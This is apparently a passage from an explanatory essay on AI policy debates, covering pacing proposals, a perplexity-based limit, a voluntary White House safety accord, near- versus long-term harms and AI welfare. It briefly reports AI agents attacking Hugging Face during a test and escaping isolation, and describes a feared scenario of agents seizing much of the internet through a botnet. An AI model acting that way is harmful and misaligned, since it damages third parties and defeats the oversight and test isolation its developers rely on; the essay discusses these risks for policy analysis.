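On what to do now, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who expect human-level AI soon only about whether to restrict access to powerful models. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it would give everyone the same help, and nobody could take it back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting powerful models to a few companies creates another danger, because one failure or bad decision could then affect everybody. Both dangers are real, and which is worse depends on how much harm a single copy of a model can do.

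The Hugging Face attack is a problem for their account because it happened during a test. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted those agents, so slow adoption did not protect anyone. They could fairly reply that the remedies are ordinary, such as better isolation of tests and legal liability for damage. But resilience also depends on being able to recover, and nobody would recover from some possible disasters.

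Recent data on AI use at work give their view some support. Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI was finishing much shorter tasks than benchmark trends had suggested. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable figures.

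### Near: pace development

People who expect human-level AI within a few years mostly ask for time. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter calling for the industry to pace development, and in September Amodei took up the call. Simplified, his argument is:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.
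2. Today's systems sometimes misbehave in ways that would be catastrophic if the systems were more capable.
3. Safety research needs time, and today's systems are good enough for researchers to learn a lot from.
4. Therefore companies should improve their systems more slowly, and use the extra time for safety.

He proposes three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, much as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

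Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly act or deceive, so studying them to make AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His advice therefore depends heavily on timing. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave this as a worry rather than a firm prediction, but the period ends in September 2027, so people can check whether it happened.

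Some outside evidence supports line 1. Anthropic let METR researchers examine its internal data and interview its staff. They found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that rate, safety research that takes two years would have to keep up with progress that used to take four. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would have given other companies a guide to going faster. That is a sensible reason, but outsiders still have to take the central finding largely on trust.

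The finding is also awkward for Anthropic, which was speeding up while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has the most to gain if everyone slows down. Amodei's best reply is that he wants governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company, so nobody would have to trust his motives. But because laws take time, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, and Karpf's objection applies fully to those standards.

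### What to measure

A limit on progress needs a measure that several companies can use. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then over *N* tokens

> log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

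A perfect predictor would score 0. On OpenAI's own program code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a recent model started to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent, and a score between 0.70 and 0.68 would mean about 50 per cent. So small changes in the score have come with very large changes in ability.

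Pachocki wants companies to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they can monitor AI systems better. He would judge that improvement by a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A preset warning sign like this suits people who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

He also describes two problems with it. Companies test on different data, so 0.70 at one may not mean the same as 0.70 at another. The score also covers only a model's initial training on text, so a company could stop at the agreed score and still make its systems far more capable through reinforcement learning or by letting them reason for longer. In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He finds the measure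 excellent for research but thinks a limit based on it would need other rules alongside it.

Companies could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign a very low probability to every "z" in the test text, and the resulting poor score would make it look less capable than it is. They think the proposal would do some good, but less than other ways of pacing.

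Governments are a bigger obstacle than the choice of measure. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. That charge has some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, which to the Chinese government looks like a request to stay behind.

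### The White House accord

What the companies signed on 29 September was much weaker than what Amodei had asked for. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing a one-page accord on "super intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it has four layers:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
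2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" do what it describes. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the US government team that reviews foreign investments says any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. Gary Marcus noted that the text contains nothing about pacing, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The legal scholar Kimberlee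 Weatherall said it lets companies define safety for themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord for Meta, called it a starting point. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since added deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company could meet every deadline without disclosing a damning report.

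A law could require publication. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support bills that would require developers of the most advanced models to manage those models' risks. Other proposals include mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump remains president, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

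### Present harms and future ones

Many people who study AI's current harms think that talk of superintelligence hinders their work. The journal *Nature* made this complaint in the title of a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics worry that warnings about future machines take attention away from people who need it now, such as those whom a program has wrongly refused a loan or a job. They also say that such warnings flatter AI companies by implying that their products could be powerful enough to end the world.

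The claim about attention is partly testable. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi described three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The first group became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants more in every case. So the amount of attention readers can give to AI's risks doesn't seem to be fixed. Research budgets and parliamentary timetables are limited, though, and the experiments don't cover those.

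In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that the two groups have more in common than they think. Some technical research serves both, since a system that explains its decisions is useful to a rejected loan applicant today and to someone supervising a more capable system later. Early choices also shape later ones. An office that collects reports of chatbot accidents now will have the staff, forms and legal powers to deal with worse accidents in ten years.

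Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone go further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, from 2020, and suggest that researchers stop relying on the two labels. They find that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different contrasts:

- whether the AI exists already or is much more advanced;
- whether its effects are immediate or last for generations;
- whether those effects are well understood or uncertain;
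- whether the concern is with harm of every size or only with extreme harm.

How advanced an AI system is doesn't determine how soon, how certain or how severe its effects will be. A government that uses today's face recognition to track its opponents could cause extreme harm that lasts for generations. A future household robot that breaks plates would be advanced, but the harm would be trivial. The break-ins of 2026 were immediate and fairly minor, while the botnet that Amodei worries about would be extreme and is still uncertain, yet both involve much the same kind of agent. Research on keeping such agents inside a test would help with both, so a funder learns very little from whether it is labelled near-term or long-term.

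Clearer labels won't remove every conflict. A foundation with £1 million may still have to choose between paying lawyers for people wrongly refused benefits and funding research on machines that don't exist yet. Both proposals work best where one measure helps with both problems.

### What people might owe to machines

So far the question has been how to protect people from machines. Some writers also ask whether machines could ever need protection from people.

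Brooks asked in 2000 what it would take for us to take a program's demand for equal rights seriously. He wrote that if the talking paper clip in Microsoft Word had asked for the vote, we would have clicked it out of existence. His two conditions were that people must be ready in their hearts to treat robots as emotional equals and that the robots must really want the rights.

His condition about people explains when we would listen, but not when we should. Brooks mentions humanity's "sad record" of refusing rights to other races, classes, religions and sexes, so our readiness to grant rights is a poor guide to who deserves them. We may also grant them too readily, since people become fond of robot vacuum cleaners and name them. What the robot wants matters more but is hard to find out. An LLM may want nothing and still write "I want to vote", because people have written such sentences.

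Brooks expected two kinds of robot. He thought we would want factory and household robots to be as free of ethical problems as a refrigerator, which nobody feels guilty about running all day and night. We would feel more and more sympathy towards the other kind, until one day they asked us to treat them as we treat each other.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people should build robots only as appliances. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, from 2010, she argues that since we decide what robots are like, we would be at fault if we made one that we owed anything to. (She later regretted the title, because readers thought of human slaves.) She thinks an owner should be able to leave a robot in a burning house without hesitating, which is easy if the robot's memory is backed up elsewhere. She also worries that people who already treat robots as persons may waste affection on machines that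 can't return it, and that manufacturers may blame robots for damage that is the manufacturers' own responsibility.

Bryson's advice is sound as long as builders know what they are building. But engineers train modern systems on examples and don't choose what goes on inside them, as Turing predicted for his child machine. A company could follow her rule in good faith and still produce something that suffers. She could answer that companies should avoid designs they don't understand, but that would rule out nearly all current AI.

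In *Artificial Suffering*, published in 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. He thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, can be in states that it experiences as bad, and can't recognize those states as mere representations. Companies can easily copy software, so if one program suffered, a million copies might soon suffer too. But researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a system is conscious, so the ban could cover almost nothing or most work on advanced AI, depending on how strictly "knowingly" is interpreted.

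In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues ask for less. They think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or be agents in a way that matters morally. They want companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of either, and prepare policies. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as an easy precaution of this kind. The main objection is that the best-known signs are unreliable in a system that learned from human writing. That makes the assessment harder, but preparing a policy takes little effort, even if the assessment never finds anything.

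All these proposals except Bryson's warning about people's affections depend on whether a machine can be conscious, which is a different question from whether it can do people's work. Landgrebe and Smith would say a machine can do neither. If Searle's Chinese room argument works, it rules out consciousness in ordinary programs but not in an artificial brain, so on his view Metzinger's ban would target the wrong laboratories if it covered chatbots.

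The date of human-level AI matters much less to the question of machine suffering. A mouse can suffer though it can't do office work, so a machine might need protection long before it reached human level. Someone who agrees with Brooks that human-level AI is 300 years away therefore can't put off the question for 300 years. Long and colleagues do rely on a date, since they base their case on systems that might exist soon. Metzinger's ban would run until 2050, but his reason for it is our ignorance, which might end sooner or last longer. Bryson's rule applies whenever people build robots.

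### Measures with shared support

People who disagree about whether human-level AI is possible, or when it will arrive, can still support the same measures. The table lists reasons for supporting them that follow from each position, whether or not people who hold that position have backed the measures.

| Measure | Impossible | Distant | Gradual | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of AI incidents | Reveal where people rely on machines too much | Provide the early warnings that Brooks expects | Help defenders adapt | Expose misbehaviour while the damage is still small |
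| Secure isolation of tests | Programs fail in unfamiliar conditions | Protects people from today's unreliable agents | Ordinary engineering practice | More capable agents could escape and do far more harm |
| Independent audits with published results | Correct exaggerated claims about AI | Let buyers and investors see past the hype | Give lawmakers better evidence | Show whether companies keep promises to slow down |
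| Stronger defences against cyberattacks | Criminals misuse AI | Useful whatever happens to AI | Help society recover from shocks | Limit what a hostile group of agents could do |
| Legal liability for what AI systems do | Machines have no will, so people are responsible | Discourages companies from selling robots before they work | Gives companies a familiar reason to be careful | Makes reckless speed more expensive |
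| No machines that pretend to have feelings | There are no feelings to express | A robot shouldn't promise more than it can deliver | Prevents misplaced trust | Makes any real signs of feeling easier to recognise |
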